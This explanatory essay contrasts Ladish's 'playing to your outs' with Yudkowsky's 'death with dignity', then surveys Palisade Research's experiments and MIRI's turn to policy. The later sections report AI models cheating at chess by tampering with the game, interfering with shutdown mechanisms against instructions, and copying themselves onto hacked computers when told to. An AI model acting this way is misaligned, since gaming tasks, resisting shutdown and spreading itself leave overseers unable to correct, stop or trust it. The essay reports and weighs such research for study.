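Yudkowsky's version has the same weakness, and counting in bits makes it worse. Raising the estimated chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.12% adds 0.26 bits, while raising it from 50% to 52% adds only 0.12 bits, although the second gain is a hundred times larger in percentage points. A person who decided what to sacrifice by counting bits would give up more for the smaller increase in the chance of survival. One commenter suggested that playing to outs avoids the inconsistent rankings that log odds can produce, but even if it does, a consistent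 rule can still ignore every harm except extinction.

A gain of 0.02 percentage points in the chance of survival would still save 1.6 million lives on average, counting only the eight billion or so people alive today, and anyone who also counts future generations will value it far more highly. Little would outweigh that if the estimate were right. But hardly anyone could tell so small a gain from a loss, and the same was true of the gain of one in a hundred thousand. The researcher who forgot about the other three parts of her plan was already wrong by a factor of 37. Yudkowsky refuses to break his ethics for a plan that will probably fail. That rule is crude, but people can follow it without making such a precise estimate.

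### A hundred players

A Magic player makes all her own moves, whereas one commenter on Ladish's post pictured a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership. The commenter expected them to do a lot of random things, often working against each other.

The outs that other readers proposed could easily interfere with one another. One reader hoped that a moderately capable AI system would cause enough damage to make headlines a few years before anything more dangerous arrived, which might give people a small chance to rein in the research. The same reader suggested a new Luddite movement that would slow research for ten years through shouting and political dealing. Another wanted to offer Fields medallists and Nobel laureates the salaries of sports stars to spend about a year on alignment, an idea also known as "pay Terry Tao $10M", after the mathematician. Someone counting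 on a headline disaster has less reason to prevent accidents that others are working hard to prevent, and a movement against AI research might put off some of the scientists the salaries were meant to attract.

Even slight interference between plans adds up. Suppose a hundred people each prepare for a different event. Each event has a 0.1% chance, no two can happen together, and whoever has prepared for the one that happens saves the world. If the plans don't interfere, the group has a 10% chance of success. Now suppose that each person's preparations make every other plan 1% less likely to work. With 99 others interfering, each plan keeps only 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%, of its original chance, and the total falls to 3.7%. The hundredth person then reduces the others' combined chance by exactly as much as her own plan adds. She is unlikely to notice, because she sees only a plan that might work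 and a 1% side effect on other people's.

Ladish replied to the commenter who raised this problem, but he discussed only comfortable improbabilities, saying he had thought it was enough to point to Yudkowsky's warning about them. He did not say how people with different outs should coordinate.

Work that would help with many possible surprises, such as learning how neural networks function, avoids much of this trouble. It can be worth more than specialised preparation for one event even if it is much less effective in any single case. If it is a tenth as useful in each case, for example, it is worth more once it helps with more than ten equally likely events.

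Another commenter thought this was the real difference between the two posts. According to this commenter, Yudkowsky wanted people to continue safety work that "doesn't blow up if assumptions aren't met", in case an unexpected chance to use it came along. He didn't trust anyone to think sanely about plans that improve the odds under some assumption but lower them overall. If the assumption is false, such plans tend to damage whatever opportunities remain, which is especially bad when different people commit to different plans.

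Ladish said he wasn't telling anyone to bet on one unlikely clever scheme. His claim that dying with dignity and playing to your outs are identical strategies holds up while nobody knows of any outs, but it is weaker once somebody thinks she has found one. Ladish expected most victories to involve people who had found an out and played to it, while Yudkowsky expected survival, if it came at all, to depend on a surprise that nobody had specifically predicted. If Ladish is right, someone with a promising plan should at some point commit to it. If Yudkowsky is right, she should assume the plan is much worse than it looks and put most of her effort into work that will still be useful when it fails.

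## What followed: later uses of the idea and Ladish's work at Palisade Research

People have kept linking to Ladish's essay for more than four years, often in collections of advice about living with the fear of AI. *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* discusses it alongside eight other pieces, including one by C. S. Lewis on the atomic bomb. The collection approves of Lewis's advice not to let bombs dominate our minds, but objects that he assumed nobody could do anything about the bomb. That objection doesn't apply to Ladish's essay, which mostly advises readers to look for something to do.

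An August 2026 *FAQ* on reprogenetics uses the phrase to argue about funding and careers. Reprogenetics means choosing or changing the genes of future children, in this case to make some of them far more intelligent. The author thinks alignment is too hard for people as they are now, and hopes that much cleverer people could solve it or find some other way to survive. The FAQ concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if dangerous AI arrives within 15 years, when these children would still be at school, but argues that outs are scarce and that this is one of them.

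The FAQ supports this with a calculation. Suppose uncontrollable AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and the new generation would end the danger in year 50. Humanity would have a 7.7% chance of lasting that long. If extra funding let the new generation end the danger in year 40, the chance would rise to 12.9%, a gain of about five percentage points. With a 10% chance of arrival each year, the gain is about one point, and with 20% it is about a hundredth of a point, so the case depends heavily on the forecast. A 10% annual chance means a 79% chance of arrival within 15 years, and the author thinks it would be unreasonable to be much more confident than that in an early date.

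The FAQ also makes a pause or ban on dangerous AI research a top priority, but argues that a pause only delays the danger unless people also work on a lasting solution. This is close to what Ladish meant by working on one part of a plan while doubting the rest. The whole plan needs a pause that lasts for decades, biotechnology that works, and children who grow up willing and able to solve the problem, so calling the children an out makes the plan sound more complete than it is.

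### How Palisade hopes to reduce the risk

Ladish has mostly worked on a different part of the problem, getting people to see the danger in time to slow down. He founded Palisade Research in 2023. Before that, he helped build Anthropic's information security programme through his consulting company, Gordian, according to Foresight Institute's short profile *Jeffrey Ladish*. Palisade describes its mission as helping people and institutions gain the understanding they need to avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". Its staff also call this loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems.

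*Help keep AI under human control*, a December 2025 fundraising appeal from Palisade Research, explains how the organization's work is supposed to help. AI companies are trying to build fully autonomous AI researchers, while the US government has limited capacity to judge whether such systems might escape control and almost no power to restrict them. Palisade therefore starts by testing what leading models can do and how they behave when a human instruction gets in their way. Its staff then show the results to officials and the public, along with important findings from other groups that haven't reached Washington. They also plan to help policymakers draft proposals, so that these are ready when events make officials want to act. Yudkowsky had similarly told people to prepare for a good surprise, although the event that moves a government to act may well be a bad one.

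Palisade puts a lot of effort into learning what changes people's minds. A colleague of Ladish's said that in 2025 staff held about 65 sessions with small groups of paid participants, mostly to find out where Palisade's explanations confused people. In one exercise, participants spent a few minutes on a simple cipher and then watched an AI model try one idea after another until it solved it, usually faster than they had. Many had insisted that AI can't really think or be creative, but stopped raising this objection afterwards. An earlier version with a graduate-level mathematics problem had much less effect because nobody could follow what the model was doing.

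By the end of 2025, Palisade had a full-time presence in Washington and had briefed dozens of policymakers. Representative Scott Perry cited its shutdown experiments in a House hearing, and its videos had reached 800,000 views on Instagram in just over a month. People are paying attention, but the plan depends on officials making different decisions as a result, and none of this shows that any official has done so.

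### What the experiments found

In February 2025, Palisade Research published an experiment in which it told AI models to win against a strong chess program. Some were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Developers train these partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, often cheated by tampering with the game. Two models of an older kind, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. Palisade later repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3 and found a larger effect.

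In July 2025, Palisade reported that OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. In February 2026, it showed the same behaviour in a robot dog controlled by a language model. Telling the model to allow shutdown made resistance rarer in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it. The robot added little scientifically. In *All Compute Is Food*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ladish said its main effect was to make the finding more visceral. He added that nobody is in danger of losing control of models at this level, because the developer can always pull the plug.

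Other experiments tested what models were able to do. In November 2025, Palisade reported that GPT-5 had come 25th in one of the year's hardest hacking competitions, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. By May 2026, Palisade had tested whether models could copy themselves from one computer to another without being given access. The researchers set up four computers with known weaknesses and told a model to break into the next machine, install a working copy of itself there and have the copy continue. Qwen models, which anyone can download and run, succeeded in a fair share of attempts. Ladish said they could not have done this at all a year earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better, although it had to copy a Qwen model because the researchers didn't have Claude's files.

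This experiment shows that models can replicate when someone tells them to. Ladish said it didn't test whether they would do so without being told. The experiment also left out a practical obstacle. Most computers lack the powerful chips that a capable model needs, and the models in the experiment didn't have to search for machines that had them. Ladish thought this search would be somewhat difficult but wouldn't offer much protection, since millions of such chips exist.

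### Do the prompts explain it?

Critics of the shutdown experiments have argued that the wording of the instructions produced the behaviour. According to Ladish, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and his team considered that the models might want to survive, or might be confused by conflicting instructions to finish the task and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it. Nanda's team wrote much clearer instructions that gave shutdown the highest priority, and favoured confusion as the explanation.

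Ladish replied that the critics had left out the explanation Palisade thought most likely, a strong drive to complete tasks. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, so the model may learn to treat a shutdown as one more obstacle. He said Palisade had then tried the critics' exact prompts on a range of models, and some still sometimes resisted shutdown. He agreed that ambiguous instructions were part of the cause and that the models probably weren't afraid of dying.

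If clearer wording reduces the behaviour, confusion must explain some of it. The remaining cases are harder to explain that way, because the models usually understand much subtler instructions than "allow yourself to be shut down". But those cases don't prove that a drive to finish tasks is responsible. It would help to test shutdowns that come after the work is finished, when a drive to survive should still give a model a reason to resist but a drive to finish tasks should not. Ladish said he would change his mind if it turned out the models simply hadn't understood what the user wanted.

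The cause matters because a developer can fix confusion by writing better instructions, but a drive that comes from training may require different training. The cause makes little difference, though, to someone trying to stop the machine. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, added that with billions of potential users, someone will write any prompt that could be written. Ladish agreed that a model isn't robustly aligned if the wrong wording can make it misbehave.

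### Research that aims to persuade

Critics have also questioned Palisade's motives. One wrote that you can roughly guess its results by asking what evidence would support its staff's opinions. Another went through Palisade's publications from before 2025 and found that most were about people misusing AI, for example by cheaply removing a model's safety training or faking somebody's voice, and hardly any were about AI systems acting on their own. The critic concluded that the projects' common feature was that they were scary. Ladish's colleague largely accepted this description of the early work, and said Palisade had begun with "scary demos" and tests of hacking ability before its focus narrowed.

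Ladish answered the charge of motivated research by comparing Palisade to scientists who believe that cigarettes cause cancer. Such scientists want to show the link because they think it is real and important, and an outsider could probably guess their results. They can still do good research if they report negative results and don't overstate their claims. Ladish said he often couldn't predict what the models would do. He had expected some to cheat at chess but didn't know which ones would, and some of their methods surprised him. Palisade also publishes its code and transcripts so that others can check the work.

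Ladish had invited disagreement before the criticism, too. *Bounty for Evidence on Some of Palisade Research's Beliefs* (benwr and Ladish, 2024) listed 21 of the organisation's beliefs about AI and offered at least $20 each for the best evidence for and the best evidence against every belief. One reader disputed the belief that a powerful misaligned AI would end up in a life-or-death conflict with humans over resources. The reader argued that such an AI might find it easier to take minerals from asteroids and energy from orbit, and might care just enough about humans to leave them the Earth. The prizes were small, but offering to pay for the best opposing arguments suggests that the group had not already settled on its conclusions.

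The comparison with cigarettes works for honesty, but less well for method. Researchers who study smoking compare cancer rates in smokers and non-smokers, so they can measure how large the danger is. Palisade instead looks for situations in which a model misbehaves. Publishing the transcripts lets other people check what happened, but not how many less interesting situations went unreported. That is acceptable if the claim is only that something can happen. In its own appeal, Palisade calls most current behavioural research "existence proofs" and says that they reveal less than its staff would like about when and why models act as they do. For 2026, it planned to vary prompts, environments and models systematically, which should help.

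Even a careful claim can change when someone repeats it in public. Perry told the House hearing that the AI had "chosen on occasion to further its goals" instead of those of the people who wrote the code. He was right to say "on occasion", but a listener could easily take "its goals" to mean that the model had developed ambitions of its own. Ladish thinks it was trying too hard to finish the task it had been given.

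### Ladish's strategy in 2026

Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that he saw no sign of current models pursuing secret long-term plans, and that he liked working with them. He worried that they cheat most on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. Whether a powerful system is steering humanity well over the next 20 or 50 years is among the hardest things to check, so he expected alignment to fail where it matters most. Models' good moral advice did little to reassure him, because the same models also lie and cheat. He had grown up in a strict religious community, where he learned to look like a good Christian boy and did as he pleased when nobody was watching. He feared that training would teach models to do the same.

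Ladish therefore wants researchers to understand how training shapes a model's motives before companies hand AI development over to AI systems. Such systems could design better successors, which could then do the same, until their abilities grew far faster than people could follow. Ladish called it "pretty insane" to attempt such an intelligence explosion now, though he thought it plausible that people would be ready in five or ten years.

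Each company fears that if it holds back, a less careful rival will go ahead. Ladish proposed an agreement between governments, above all the United States and China. Each would know where the other's advanced chips are and roughly what they are being used for, and both would refrain from letting AI improve itself without limit. They could still use AI for medicine and ordinary products. He thought the monitoring was technically feasible and that politics was the main difficulty. Labenz said an international agreement was the only strategy Ladish really believed would work. Ladish's own claim was slightly weaker: he said this was where "most of my hope is", and he also wanted many more attempts at different technical approaches.

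Ladish doesn't seem to have described any of this as playing to his outs, so the connection is an interpretation. The best evidence for it is that in 2022 he already described the search for ways to govern AI that would buy time and calm the race as one of the things a person looking for outs might do. Palisade's early work fits less well, because demonstrations of faked voices and of removing models' safety training had little to do with an agreement of this kind. A security specialist might also have founded a group to test AI hacking without having the idea of outs in mind.

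The agreement also isn't quite an out in the Magic player's sense, because signing it wouldn't win the game. Researchers would still have to use the extra time to learn how to make AI systems trustworthy, and they might fail. The agreement is closer to what Ladish called a necessary part, and it is necessary only if he is right that companies can't solve alignment while racing each other. If alignment is easier than he thinks, humanity could survive without a treaty.

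Joe Collman's warning about plans to buy time applies here too, though briefing officials is much milder than the plans he feared. Palisade can't control what officials conclude from what it shows them. An official who learns that AI agents can break into computers on a large scale may decide to limit them, or may decide that his own country needs better ones before China gets them. Ladish recognised the danger of this kind of rivalry, and described a future in which each country becomes paranoid that the other's agents have secretly taken over its computers.

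### MIRI's turn to public warning

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has moved in the same direction. MIRI (2025) describes technical research as its main focus from 2000 until about 2022, the year of the "Death with Dignity" post. In 2023, it made policy and communications its priorities. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. They also thought the release of ChatGPT had made the public and policymakers much more willing to discuss the danger, so governments might now act.

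In Yudkowsky's terms, this was a good surprise. MIRI hadn't predicted it, but could use it because its staff had spent years thinking about the problem. Ladish could also cite the episode as an example of playing to outs, since MIRI then identified a possible way to win and committed most of its effort to it.

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. It became a New York Times bestseller, and MIRI published a draft treaty to go with it. Palisade helped Soares prepare for his interviews. In its fundraising appeal that winter, MIRI wrote that "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody had yet built a superintelligence and governments could still prevent it. Several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but MIRI acknowledged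 that it did not yet know how much action would follow.

A commenter on MIRI's announcement predicted that the change would gain MIRI little political influence and discourage people from technical work that might have helped. If the commenter is right, MIRI's blunt message that alignment won't be solved in time also weakens Ladish's plan, which depends on such work.

Ladish and MIRI both want governments to stop the race, but they differ on what should happen next. Ladish wants time for research into how AI systems work, and thinks five or ten years might be enough. When MIRI announced its new strategy, it said that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't think humanity should attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, and that people should first find ways to make themselves smarter. If that means waiting for a more intelligent generation to grow up, as the reprogenetics FAQ proposes,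 the oldest members of that generation would still be children when a ten-year pause ended.
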